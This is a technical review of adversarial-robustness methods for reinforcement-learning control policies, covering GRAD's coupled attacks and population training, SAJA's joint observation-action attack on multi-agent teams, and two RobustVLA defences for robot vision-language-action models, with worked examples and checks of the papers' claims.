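GRAD usually sets ε̄ to ε/5, which is 0.04 for Hopper's action budget of 0.2. An adversary that has just added 0.2 to a motor command must then add between 0.16 and 0.2 at the next step, and it needs ten steps to reach −0.2.

The second limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. Two perturbations within the budget can differ by at most the sum of their sizes:

‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ‖p_{t+1}‖ + ‖p_t‖ ≤ 2ε.

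On Hopper this is 0.4, the distance from −0.2 to 0.2. The ordinary problem is therefore a special case of the coupled one.

Coupling restricts the adversary more with some controllers than with others. In the earlier one-dimensional system, x' = 0.9x + u + η, with accurate readings, |η| ≤ 0.2 and the controller u = −kx, the worst attack for k between 0 and 0.9 holds η at its limit forever, which coupling allows. But a controller with k = 1.5 overcorrects, so that x' = −0.6x + η and the state tends to change sign at every step. Without coupling, the adversary can flip the sign of η whenever the state changes sign, which drives |x| to 0.5. With coupling at ε̄ = 0.04, its best attack alternates η between 0.2 and 0.16, and |x| reaches only about 0.16.

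A controller with memory can benefit far more. It can work out the last actuator error from the last movement, since η_{t−1} = x_t − 0.9x_{t−1} − u_{t−1}, and subtract it from the next command:

u_t = −0.9x_t − η_{t−1}, which gives x_{t+1} = η_t − η_{t−1}.

With memory, the controller keeps |x| below 0.04 under coupling, compared with 0.2 for the best controller without memory. But if the adversary can jump from −0.2 to 0.2, |x| reaches 0.4, twice as far as without memory. A policy that relies on perturbations being gradual can therefore do worse against sudden ones. GRAD's agents have memory and train only on coupled attacks, so their performance against uncoupled attacks has to be tested.

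The adversary needs memory too, because its last perturbation determines which ones it may choose next. In GRAD, both sides use an LSTM.

### A growing population on each side

GRAD adapts an algorithm called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It addresses the main weakness of alternating training, in which an agent that adapts to the newest adversary may forget how to deal with earlier ones. PSRO keeps every policy it has trained. Each round has four steps:

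1. Play every agent against every adversary and enter the average returns in a payoff table.
2. From the table, compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures (one over the agents and one over the adversaries) such that neither side can gain by changing its own mixture.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs.
4. Add both to the collections. Stop if neither does appreciably better than the existing mixtures, and otherwise start again.

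In this invented example, one walker has learned to brace against pushes from the left and another against pushes from the right. There are two adversaries, one for each side. The table gives the walkers' returns.

| Agent | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Braced for the left | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Braced for the right | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Alternating training can cycle here. If the agent braces for a push from the left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The agent then braces for the right, the adversary switches back to the left, and the agent returns to bracing for the left.

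At the equilibrium, the agents' mixture uses the left-braced walker a third of the time, the adversaries' mixture pushes from the left two thirds of the time, and the average return is 2,333. Suppose the new agent, trained against this mixture of pushes, learns a wide stance that earns 2,600 against either push, and the new adversary learns to switch sides halfway through a stride, which holds both old walkers to 1,800. The difference between these two returns, 800, measures how far the old mixtures were from an equilibrium of the full game. PSRO then fills in the new row and column.

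| Agent | Left | Right | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braced for the left | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Braced for the right | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Wide stance | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,200 |

All the weight now moves to the wide stance and the switching adversary, and the next round trains against those two.

Lanctot and colleagues point out that training only against the latest opponent is a special case of PSRO, in which the mixture puts all its weight on that opponent. ATLA follows PSRO even less closely, because it trains each side only briefly before switching to the other. Liang and colleagues argue in the preprint that this is too little training for either side to find its best response.

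PSRO's drawbacks are longer training and a growing table. With n policies on each side, the next round adds 2n + 1 pairings, and in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially. The titles of two papers from early 2026, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* and *Simulation-Free PSRO*, suggest that researchers are still trying to reduce both the training time and the work of filling in the table.

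The algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and a robot would draw one per episode. The equilibrium return applies only if the attacker doesn't know which one was drawn. In the first table, the mixture earns at least 2,333 on average, but an attacker who knows that the left-braced walker is in use can push from the right and limit its return to 1,000.

### What the convergence proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and the number of actions is finite. They show that until the mixtures are close to an equilibrium, each round adds at least one deterministic policy that neither collection contained before. Only finitely many such policies exist, so the process must end.

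Training may take a long time to end, because even 100 states and 3 actions allow 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies without memory, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In the MuJoCo tasks the actions are continuous, so there are infinitely many policies and the argument, which relies on a finite number, fails. The proof also assumes that every newly trained policy comes within a small fixed distance of the best possible response, which PPO can't guarantee. The experiments provide direct evidence that the attackers often missed the best response by a wide margin.

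### One direction for two channels

Liang and colleagues call their joint adversary a *mixed adversary*. It extends PA-AD by giving the learned director a second actor:

1. The director receives the true state and outputs a direction d in which to push the agent's action.
2. The first actor searches the observation budget for a false reading that moves the policy's action in direction d.
3. The second actor shifts the action itself in direction d, within the action budget.

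On Ant, the director outputs 8 numbers, as in PA-AD, whereas an adversary that chose every perturbation directly would have to output 119. Learning to attack both observations and actions is therefore no harder than learning to attack one of them.

The printed pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. In it, the agent acts on the false observation, then acts again on the true state, and the adversary shifts only the second action. If the program worked this way, no executed action would be affected by both perturbations. The paper's text describes an adversary that perturbs both the observation and the action at each step, so the error may be only in the printed pseudocode. The lines look like an edited version of the preprint's pseudocode, where the two actions belong to the two branches of an if/else.

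In the preprint, the adversary attacks either the observation or the action at each step, never both. The director outputs an extra number between −1 and 1, whose sign determines which one is attacked. Liang and colleagues say they preferred this design "considering the attack budget and cost". The adversary is still joint, but it is weaker than one that can perturb both in a single step.

How much does the published adversary lose by using one direction for both channels? For a policy without memory, possibly very little. Suppose that a small change Δa in the executed action changes the future return by pᵀΔa, and that a false reading δ changes the policy's action by Jδ, where J is the matrix of the policy's slopes. With an actuator error η as well, the total effect is

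pᵀJδ + pᵀη.

Both terms are lowest when the two perturbations move the action as far as they can against p, so the same direction, −p, works for both. In the one-dimensional system, when the director pushes x upwards, the first actor sets δ = −ε_s and the second sets η = +ε_a, which is the worst case.

A shared direction can weaken the adversary more when the policy has memory, as GRAD's agents do. In the cart example, the adversary turned the wheels and hid the drift with a false reading. To deceive a policy with memory, that reading has to match the position the policy's own commands would have produced. Such a reading leaves the present command unchanged, so an actor that searches for a change in the command will not select it.

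The shared direction also makes it hard to perturb only one channel. Suppose a small swerve would take a car into a parked van and a large one would take it safely past. Perturbing only the action might cause the crash, while pushing both channels to their limits could steer the car past the van. A director with a separate direction and strength for each channel would avoid both problems. On Ant it would need about 18 outputs, far fewer than 119.

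### How Liang and colleagues tested GRAD

The tests covered Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Agents and adversaries trained with PPO, and each had an LSTM with 64 units. The observation budgets were the same as in the earlier studies, with 0.1 on Humanoid. The action budgets were 0.15 on Ant and Humanoid and 0.2 on the other three. Both ε and ε̄ rose from zero to their full values during the first half of training.

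Liang and colleagues trained ten agents for each set-up and reported the one with the median robustness. They trained new attackers from scratch against each finished agent and averaged the agent's return over 100 episodes. This follows the evaluation rule set out at the start, except that the reported results for the jointly trained agent don't include attackers limited to a single channel.

GRAD's two main competitors were WocaR-RL and ATLA. WocaR-RL trains without an attacker and prepares the agent only for false observations. ATLA was trained with the same kind of adversary as GRAD, and the published paper calls the version attacked on both channels Mixed-ATLA. Like GRAD, Mixed-ATLA faces coupled attacks on both channels, but it lacks the growing collections. The ATLA agents also had only a fifth to a half as many training steps as GRAD, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit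 of the collections from that of longer training.

Each cell in the table gives the lowest return under uncoupled attack, then under coupled attack. "Either" stands for the preprint's adversary, which picks a channel at every step. The ATLA rows combine two agents, one trained on uncoupled attacks and the other on coupled attacks, each tested only on the kind it was trained on. Each GRAD row shows a different agent, trained on coupled attacks of the type named in the first column.

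| Attack | Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | ATLA | 2,532 / 2,286 | 2,241 / 2,095 | 3,849 / 3,572 | 2,874 / 2,594 | 1,435 / 1,462 |
| Observation | WocaR-RL | 2,570 / 2,298 | 2,715 / 2,562 | 4,225 / 4,136 | 3,145 / 3,046 | 2,236 / 1,974 |
| Observation | GRAD | 2,899 / 2,867 | 3,108 / 2,945 | 4,447 / 4,526 | 3,397 / 3,519 | 2,787 / 2,864 |
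| Action | ATLA | 2,872 / 2,625 | 3,108 / 2,780 | 3,994 / 3,815 | 2,752 / 3,382 | 3,120 / 3,092 |
| Action | WocaR-RL | 2,943 / 2,673 | 3,269 / 2,860 | 3,840 / 4,018 | 3,345 / 3,260 | 3,419 / 3,132 |
| Action | GRAD | 3,039 / 3,125 | 3,298 / 3,179 | 4,016 / 4,320 | 3,569 / 3,619 | 4,106 / 4,156 |
| Either | ATLA | 2,294 / 1,994 | 2,503 / 2,492 | 4,028 / 3,694 | 2,750 / 3,145 | 1,981 / 1,972 |
| Either | WocaR-RL | 2,469 / 2,297 | 2,594 / 2,497 | 4,012 / 3,935 | 3,024 / 2,887 | 2,263 / 2,180 |
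| Either | GRAD | 2,846 / 3,051 | 2,897 / 2,932 | 4,168 / 4,096 | 3,286 / 3,336 | 3,042 / 3,295 |

GRAD has the highest return in every comparison, though under uncoupled action attacks its lead on Walker2d and HalfCheetah is smaller than the uncertainty. The agents trained against attacks on both observations and actions have clean returns ranging from 3,420 on Hopper to 6,123 on HalfCheetah, about the same as the ATLA agents. Under the stronger of the two attacks, they keep 83 percent of their clean return on Hopper and 52 percent on Humanoid.

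The agents also withstand uncoupled attacks, though the example of the controller with memory suggested they might not. Either the agents didn't learn to rely on gradual changes, or the uncoupled attackers didn't learn to exploit that reliance.

In the published paper, Liang and colleagues also applied the coupling limit to the average perturbation over the last ten steps, and GRAD again did better than WocaR-RL and ATLA on all five tasks. GRAD outperformed the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues when random actions replaced up to 20 percent of the agent's own. With stiffer joints or a weaker actuator, GRAD earned higher returns than two agents trained for changed dynamics, although its lead on Walker2d was slight (4,204 against 4,129 for the better of the two).

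### The size of the margins

Liang and colleagues report that, against the mixed adversary, GRAD beats the other methods by over 20 percent on Humanoid without coupling. With coupling, they report margins of 30 percent on several tasks and at least 10 percent on every task. The published paper shows these returns only in bar charts. In the preprint, they make the same claims in almost the same words about the adversary that picks one channel at a time, and they give the numbers needed to check them.

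The claim about Humanoid without coupling holds, since GRAD is 34 percent ahead of WocaR-RL. The claim of at least a 10 percent margin with coupling fails on HalfCheetah, where GRAD is 4 percent ahead of WocaR-RL, and on Ant, where it is 6 percent ahead of ATLA. The margins with coupling are 33 percent on Hopper and 51 percent on Humanoid.

The preprint and the published paper also differ on the result for coupled observation attacks. The published paper reports that GRAD's average performance is 45 percent higher than that of the strongest baseline. The preprint reports a gain of "up to 45%", and its table shows that margin only on Humanoid, with an average gain of 22 percent over the five tasks.

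The preprint's standard errors are small, mostly between 15 and 40 points, but they describe only the variation between episodes of one agent. How much the ten agents in a set-up differed is unknown. Baseline results also vary greatly between studies. In the VALT study, the strongest attack on a retrained WocaR-RL agent reduced its return on Ant to −637. With the same observation budget, WocaR-RL's lowest return under observation attacks in the preprint is 3,046, so either the training differed or one set of attackers was much stronger.

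### Why the coupled attacks looked stronger

Against WocaR-RL, the coupled attack does more harm than the uncoupled one in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table. Liang and colleagues conclude that methods built for ordinary attacks are vulnerable to coupled ones. But an uncoupled attacker is also allowed to use every coupled perturbation, so the worst-case return without coupling can't be higher than the return under the coupled attack. On Humanoid, for example, WocaR-RL's return of 2,236 under uncoupled observation attacks is at least 262 points above the worst case.

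Coupling must therefore have made good attacks easier to find. Liang and colleagues list this as one of its benefits, because the adversary has fewer options to search at each step. They also suggest that steady pressure in one direction upsets a body's balance more than alternating pushes do. An adversary that explores at random will seldom push the same way for twenty steps in a row, but with coupling it tends to do so by default.

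Their experiments with different values of ε̄ also suggest that the attackers were not optimal. The attack on WocaR-RL did the most harm at ε̄ = 0.02, and the agent's return rose as they relaxed the limit. With optimal attackers, the return would have fallen or stayed the same, because a looser limit permits everything a tighter one does.

Coupled attackers are useful even to an evaluator who doesn't expect real perturbations to be gradual. The evaluator can train both coupled and uncoupled attackers and take the lower return as the estimate of the uncoupled worst case. By this estimate, for the attack on either observations or actions, GRAD's return is higher than WocaR-RL's by 24 percent on Hopper, 16 percent on Walker2d, 4 percent on HalfCheetah, 14 percent on Ant and 40 percent on Humanoid.

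Likewise, an attacker that can use either channel should do at least as much harm as one limited to a single channel with the same budgets. This is easy to check on WocaR-RL's agents, since their training doesn't depend on the attack. On HalfCheetah without coupling, WocaR-RL scored 4,012 against the either-channel attacker and 3,840 against the action-only attacker. On Humanoid with coupling, it scored 2,180 against the either-channel attacker and 1,974 against the observation-only attacker. In both cases, the joint search missed a stronger attack that the single-channel search found. GRAD's joint-trained agents may have similar weaknesses, which an attacker limited to one channel could expose.

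### Does training on both channels help?

One could answer this by training three GRAD agents, one on observation attacks, one on action attacks and one on both, and testing each against all three kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues trained all three but describe testing each only against the kind of attack it trained on. In the preprint's chart for Ant, the legend lists an ATLA agent trained only on observation attacks among those tested against the adversary that can attack either channel. The text doesn't mention such a test, and the matching chart for Humanoid lists the agent trained on both channels, so the legend may be wrong.

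Training GRAD agents against attacks on both channels may have reduced their robustness to false observations only slightly, though the evidence is indirect. An attacker that can use either channel can copy any observation attack, so if its search were perfect, the agent's return against it would be a lower bound on the return under observation attacks. Without coupling, this bound is 2,846 on Hopper and 3,042 on Humanoid for the jointly trained agents, close to the 2,899 and 2,787 achieved by agents trained only against observation attacks. But the search was not perfect, and the comparison does not show how agents trained on one channel would perform against attacks on both.

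WocaR-RL's results complicate the case for training on both observation and action attacks. WocaR-RL trains agents only against false observations, yet on four of the five tasks they did better under uncoupled action attacks than ATLA agents trained on exactly those attacks. Against the either-channel adversary, they scored higher than ATLA agents trained on both channels in eight of ten comparisons. ATLA's short training may explain some of this. WocaR-RL's critic may explain more, because it estimates value as if the next action will be the worst that a false observation could cause. That estimate is the same whether a false reading or a faulty motor causes the bad action, so the agent learns to avoid states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce its reward.

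## SAJA: whether a joint attack does more harm than a single one

*SAJA* introduces a state-action joint attack, also called SAJA, and tests it on teams of agents with continuous actions. The paper claims that perturbing observations and actions together has a synergistic effect. This is a stronger claim than that a joint attack does more harm than a single one, which is expected because the joint attacker has two perturbation budgets instead of one. The published returns are detailed enough to check for synergy, and they show almost none.

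### Additive and more-than-additive harm

Call the drop in return the *harm*, D. The interaction between the channels is then

I = D_both − D_observation − D_action,

where the joint attack uses the same two budgets as the single attacks. If I is zero, the harms simply add up. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula of the same form for the interaction between several attacked agents, though they measure safety costs rather than lost return.

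The one-dimensional controller with k = 0.9 shows how much the comparison between joint and single attacks depends on the measure of harm. Its worst-case distance from the target is 0.9ε_s + ε_a. The table gives this distance and its square, either of which could serve as the cost.

| Attack | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, ε_s = 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Action only, ε_a = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
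| Both, ε_s = 1 and ε_a = 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Observation only, ε_s = 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Action only, ε_a = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The harm is additive when measured by distance, since 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. When it is measured by squared distance, the joint attack does 1.21 of harm, well above the single attacks' combined 0.85. This happens only because squaring makes large deviations count disproportionately more than small ones. It doesn't mean that splitting a fixed total between the channels is a good idea, since the last row shows that an attacker could do even more harm by using the whole total of 1.2 on actions.

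A joint attack can also use each channel for a different purpose. Suppose a cart drives straight along a ledge, 25 centimetres from the drop, and stops if its sensor shows it more than 10 centimetres off course. The penalty is 2 points for stopping and 10 for falling. An actuator error that pushes the cart 4 centimetres sideways per step triggers the stop at the third step, and a false reading alone can at worst trigger the stop. An attacker who pushes the cart and also hides up to 15 centimetres of the drift makes it fall. The joint attack does 10 points of harm, compared with 4 for the two single attacks added together, even though no sensor error could cause the fall by itself.

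### How the attack works

SAJA attacks teams trained with MADDPG or FACMAC, two actor-critic methods for cooperating agents. Each agent's policy network takes only that agent's observation as input. During training, a central critic Q scores the actions of the whole team. At every time step, the attack randomly selects which agents to attack and computes their perturbations in two phases.

In the first phase, it looks for a false observation s + δ that maximizes

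L_s = −αQ(s + δ, a′) + β‖a′ − a₀‖,

where a′ = μ(s + δ) is the action the policies choose from the false observation and a₀ = μ(s) is the action they would have chosen from the true one. The first term favours observations with a low critic score, and the second favours a large change in the action. The search takes 20 steps of PGD within the budget ε_s.

The second phase holds the false observation s* fixed and starts from the action μ(s*). Another 20 steps look for an executed action a within ε_a of μ(s*) that maximizes

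L_a = −αQ(s*, a) + β‖a − a₀‖.

The weights are α = 0.01 and β = 0.99. SAJA computes both perturbations from gradients each time, whereas GRAD's mixed adversary learns from experience which way to push the action. SAJA is a white-box attack that requires the parameters of the policies and the critic, the true state, and the ability to alter both sensor readings and commands. The critic may be hard to obtain in practice, because a deployed team doesn't need it.

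SAJA's use of the critic is flawed because both phases evaluate it at the false state, while the environment moves from the true one. Suppose the reward for the controller with k = 0.9 is minus the square of the next x. The exact critic is then Q(x, u) = −(0.9x + u)². At the false reading x + δ, the critic's value for the action −0.9(x + δ) is zero for every δ, so every false reading looks harmless. At the true state, the value of the same action is −(0.9δ)².

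The distance term can make up for this. In the example it equals 0.9|δ| in the first phase, so it favours large sensor errors once the search has moved away from zero. In the second phase it equals |−0.9δ + η|, which is largest when the actuator error η shifts the action in the same direction as the false reading does. The critic's value, still computed at the false state, does not depend on the sign of η. Consistent with this, in the ablation on defended teams the distance term alone did more harm than the critic term alone in 10 of 15 settings, and the combination did more harm than either in 12.

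The search is greedy, since it considers one step at a time. *SAJA* claims to prove that the greedy attack falls short of the best long-run attack by at most 2ε_Q/(1 − γ) in value, where ε_Q is the critic's largest error. The greedy attack would then be optimal with a perfect critic, but the earlier example of a cart lured off a ledge shows that it isn't always. The proof discards a term that grows with the harm the attack does and may not be small.

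### What the returns show

The experiments use two predator-prey tasks in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, where agents move around a plane. In one task, three predators chase one prey, and in the other, six chase two. Each predator observes 16 numbers in the smaller task and 30 in the larger, and its action is two continuous numbers between −1 and 1. The budgets are ε_s = 0.02 and ε_a = 0.05.

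The table shows average team returns when three agents are attacked, which is the whole team in the smaller task and half the team in the larger one. The observation-only and action-only attacks each run only one phase of SAJA.

| Team | Clean | Random observation noise | Observation only | Action only | Both | Sum of single harms | Joint harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predators, FACMAC | 194.7 | 180.6 | 189.2 | 179.3 | 175.4 | 20.8 | 19.3 |
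| 3 predators, MADDPG | 134.6 | 129.1 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 6 predators, FACMAC | 311.6 | 306.8 | 307.0 | 301.2 | 296.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 6 predators, MADDPG | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 33.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The joint attack did more harm than either single attack in 10 of 12 settings on these undefended teams, with one, two or three victims. *SAJA* presents this as evidence of synergy, but the result would be the same if the harms from the two single attacks simply added together. In the first row, where the attack did the most damage, the joint harm is slightly less than the sum of the two single harms.

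The same calculation for all 27 settings in the paper, including defended teams, gives a positive interaction in 16 and a negative one in 11, with an average of about 0.2 points of return. A single setting is weak evidence because returns vary greatly between episodes. Even with 2,500 episodes behind each average, the interaction in the first row is −1.5 with a standard error of about 3.7. The data are consistent with the harms of the two attacks adding up, although noise could hide a strong interaction in one setting.

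The observation-only attack is also a weak baseline. On undefended teams, random noise of the same size did more harm than the attack's gradient search in all 12 settings. Measurements on the three-predator FACMAC team suggest this is because the search typically moved the agents' actions less than random noise did, even though nearly all the weight in its loss was on moving them. This is possibly because the distance term, like SA-PPO's penalty, gives the search no direction at the true observation, so the first step depends entirely on the critic.

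For that FACMAC team with all three agents attacked, random observation noise reduced performance by 14.1 points and the action-only attack by 15.3. If these harms added up, combining the two would reduce it by 29.4 points, far more than SAJA's 19.3. Nobody tested this combination, but the estimate suggests that SAJA does much less harm than the worst attack possible within its budgets.

### Equal total budgets

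In the comparisons above, the joint attack can perturb observations by up to 0.02 and actions by up to 0.05, while each single attack can perturb only one of these, so its total is smaller. This is the right set-up for measuring how the two attacks interact, but it can't show whether an attacker with a fixed total should split it between observations and actions.

A separate experiment does hold the total equal, using the three-predator FACMAC team with every agent attacked. It tests five totals from 0.02 to 0.10 and splits each between actions and observations in 11 ways, including all on one or the other.

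| Joint attack (ε_s + ε_a) | Total | Single attack with about the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 + 0.03 | 0.06 | Action only, 0.08 |
| 0.048 + 0.012 | 0.06 | Action only, 0.10 |
| 0.03 + 0.03 | 0.06 | Observation only, 0.04 |

Splitting the total does more harm than using it all on actions, but in the last row the observation-only attack did as much harm as the even split with two thirds of the total. Unless a larger budget weakens the attack, an observation-only attack with 0.06 would do at least as much harm as the even split. No joint attack outperformed an observation-only attack with a larger total either. As in the one-dimensional example, most of the benefit of splitting seems to come from moving budget to the more harmful channel, which here is the observations.

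The equal totals are also somewhat arbitrary. The observation and action budgets are in different units, so rescaling the observations would change which splits count as equal. In addition, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change 16 numbers per agent in the observation but only two in the action.

*SAJA* argues that the joint attack is still stealthier because it changes each number by at most 0.03, while the observation-only attack needs 0.04. The smaller changes may help against a monitor that checks the size of each sensor error. But the joint attack, unlike the observation-only attack, also makes the executed action differ from the command, and a monitor on the actuators could detect that difference. The experiments did not include a detector.

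### Defences trained on one channel

Each defended team had trained against one kind of perturbation. Two defences, adapted from PA-AD and ATLA, used false observations. The third, M3DDPG, trained each agent to assume that its teammates' actions would be slightly worse than planned. The attacks in the table target three agents.

| Team | Training | Clean | Under SAJA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
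| 3 predators, MADDPG | Undefended | 134.6 | 127.3 | 5.4% |
| | PA-AD | 140.4 | 130.7 | 6.9% |
| | ATLA | 122.3 | 113.8 | 7.0% |
| | M3DDPG | 136.3 | 127.4 | 6.6% |
| 6 predators, FACMAC | Undefended | 311.6 | 296.6 | 4.8% |
| | PA-AD | 314.4 | 299.3 | 4.8% |
| | ATLA | 316.3 | 306.2 | 3.2% |

*SAJA* concludes that existing defences can't stop the attack and that well-defended teams may be more vulnerable, because their networks give the attacker better gradients. The percentages for the smaller task fit this, but the returns don't. Under attack, the PA-AD team's return is still slightly higher than the undefended team's, and the M3DDPG team's is the same. ATLA lowers the smaller team's return with or without an attack, but it clearly helps the larger team. Part of that gain may come from longer training, since the PA-AD and ATLA teams trained for 4 million steps and the undefended teams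 for 2 million.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also found that a policy's robustness to altered actions was only weakly related to its robustness to false observations. The study trained teams without perturbations on 18 tasks, most with continuous actions, and tested them under 13 kinds of random and worst-case perturbation, but no test combined altered actions with false observations. MADDPG did comparatively well against altered actions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. The teams that SAJA attacked had also trained with such noise, at a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the attack's action budget, which may be why random action errors hardly affected them.

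No one trained against SAJA itself. The closest case is IBAL, described in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it mainly on StarCraft battles with discrete actions. In each training episode, IBAL randomly splits the agents into two groups and blanks out the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other. With some probability, it also replaces one group's actions with those least informative about what the other group is doing. The attack is meant to disrupt cooperation and doesn't search for the lowest return.

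Lee and colleagues also trained one version without the observation attack and another without the action attack. In a battle with eight marines, one of them disabled, both versions won substantially less often than the one trained on both attacks. GRAD's experiments lack this kind of comparison, though a disabled teammate is a different problem from a bounded error in a sensor or motor.

### From a team to a single agent

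SAJA's two phases work unchanged for a single agent if a critic can score actions. DDPG and SAC have such a critic, but someone attacking a PPO policy would have to train one.

The measured harm is harder to transfer to a single robot, which has no teammates to compensate when it is attacked. Zhu and colleagues call this compensation cooperative resistance. The three-predator results with every agent attacked are the closest to the single-agent case, because no teammate is unaffected. Even there, the attack reduced the return by less than 10 percent.

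Unlike a predator on an open plane, a walking robot can also fall. Two errors that it could survive separately may together push it past the point of recovery, which would make the joint harm much larger than the sum of the separate harms. MuJoCo walkers would therefore be a better test for interaction, with each channel's budget held fixed across the single and joint attacks. The attacker would also need a better search than SAJA's. In the example of the cart that stops when it reads a large deviation, a search that rewards immediate changes in the action would favour a false reading that stops the cart at the first step. The cart would then lose 2 points, instead of the 10 it could lose if the attack let it drift over the edge.

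## Robot policies built on vision-language models: two 2025 methods

The MuJoCo policies take at most a few hundred numbers as input and learn one task by trial and error. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot arm. Engineers usually build one by attaching an action module to a large network pretrained on images and text, then training the model to imitate recorded demonstrations.

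Two defences for such models, published in October and November 2025, are both called RobustVLA. In the October paper, *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for worst-case perturbations but trained only on demonstrations. In the November paper, also titled *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning but perturbed the robot at random. Its lead author, Hongyin Zhang, is not the Zhang who developed SA-PPO and ATLA.

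Both teams tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves objects on a table. Its four task suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

### How flow matching produces an action

OpenVLA, one of the models in these studies, outputs actions as a series of discrete symbols, the way a language model outputs words. Another, π0, uses *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a short sequence of continuous actions. During training, the program draws noise ε and mixes it with a demonstrated action A:

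A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, for τ between 0 and 1.

As τ grows from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the noise to the action, at the constant velocity A − ε. If the demonstrated action is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway point is 0.1 and the velocity is 1. The network v sees A_τ and the observation o and learns to predict the velocity by minimizing

E ‖v(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²,

a loss that *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) states in the same form. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until τ reaches 1.

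### Worst-case noise in the demonstrations

Guo and colleagues had no environment to train in, so they couldn't execute a disturbed action and watch where the arm went. They perturbed the demonstrated action instead. Adding δ to A shifts the point on the line by τδ and the target velocity by δ, so the most harmful perturbation solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_a of E ‖v(A_τ + τδ, o) − (A − ε) − δ‖².

PGD searches for the worst-case perturbation in three steps of 0.01, within a budget of 0.03. The paper writes the velocity with the opposite sign, which doesn't change the loss. Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus the worst-case loss. For OpenVLA, which predicts each command as one of many bins, the perturbation may move the command by at most one bin.

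The maximum has a simple form at τ = 0, where the network's input doesn't change. If the network's prediction for one entry is off by e, the worst δ pushes the target away from the prediction and the squared error becomes (|e| + ε_a)². With a budget of 0.03, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0169 for an error of 0.1, and from 0.25 to 0.281 for an error of 0.5. The larger error gets the larger absolute increase, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' description of the term as a penalty on outliers, the demonstrations that the model fits badly. The relative increase, however, is 69 percent for the small error and 12 percent for the large one.

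Unlike the action perturbations in GRAD or OA-PI, this δ changes the network's training target and is never executed. The policy therefore never reaches the state that a disturbed action would lead to, so it doesn't practise recovering. The search also maximizes the mismatch with the demonstrations rather than the harm to the task. Pushing the gripper off a cup and pushing it to a better grip count equally if they raise the loss by the same amount.

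Guo and colleagues justify the loss as a measure of harm by reporting a correlation of −0.95 between the worst-case loss and the success rate under action noise. The correlation may have been computed from only four points, because the end points of the comparison match the results for undefended π0 and the final method in an experiment with four models. Three of those models had been trained to reduce the same loss.

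### Choosing the most harmful input

For inputs, the method relies on the fact that a blurred image or a reworded instruction doesn't change what the robot should do. It corrupts the observation and keeps the demonstrated action as the target:

‖v(A_τ, ω(o)) − (A − ε)‖²,

where ω is one of several kinds of corruption. On top of it, PGD adds pixel noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, chosen to raise the loss further.

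Training on every kind of corruption equally would waste effort on easy ones. Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. At training step n, the program picks the corruption i with the highest value of

r_i + α √(ln n / n_i),

where r_i is how much the corruption raises the loss (rescaled to a common range), n_i is how often the program has picked it, and α is 1. Suppose that after 100 steps, blur has a score of 0.5 from 60 trials and colour changes have a score of 0.2 from 10 trials. The totals are 0.78 and 0.88, so the program tries colour changes again, although they have looked less harmful so far. The printed pseudocode feeds the bandit the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest corruption. Since the paper's formula has the opposite sign, this is probably a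 misprint.

No training example contains both kinds of perturbation, because the action term uses clean observations and the input term uses clean actions.

### π0 under small action errors

Before adding any defence, Guo and colleagues tested existing models with increasing levels of noise. π0 succeeded in 96 percent of undisturbed attempts. With action noise of 0.05, or 2.5 percent of a command's range, it succeeded in 52.4 percent, and at 0.1 it failed completely. They note that reinforcement learning methods that train for action robustness often use noise of 0.1 or more. They attribute the difference to training on a fixed set of demonstrations, which contains few mistakes. One bad action takes the policy to an unfamiliar situation, where it makes another, and the errors grow with the square of the episode's length. A policy that learns by interaction can correct some of its errors,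 so they grow only linearly.

The total failure at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with other measurements of the same model. The paper doesn't specify which kind of noise it used in this test. In its main results, π0 still succeeds in 31.4 percent of attempts under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 77.5 percent for π0 under Gaussian noise of 0.1. Action errors clearly hurt π0, but how large they must be to make it fail depends heavily on their form.

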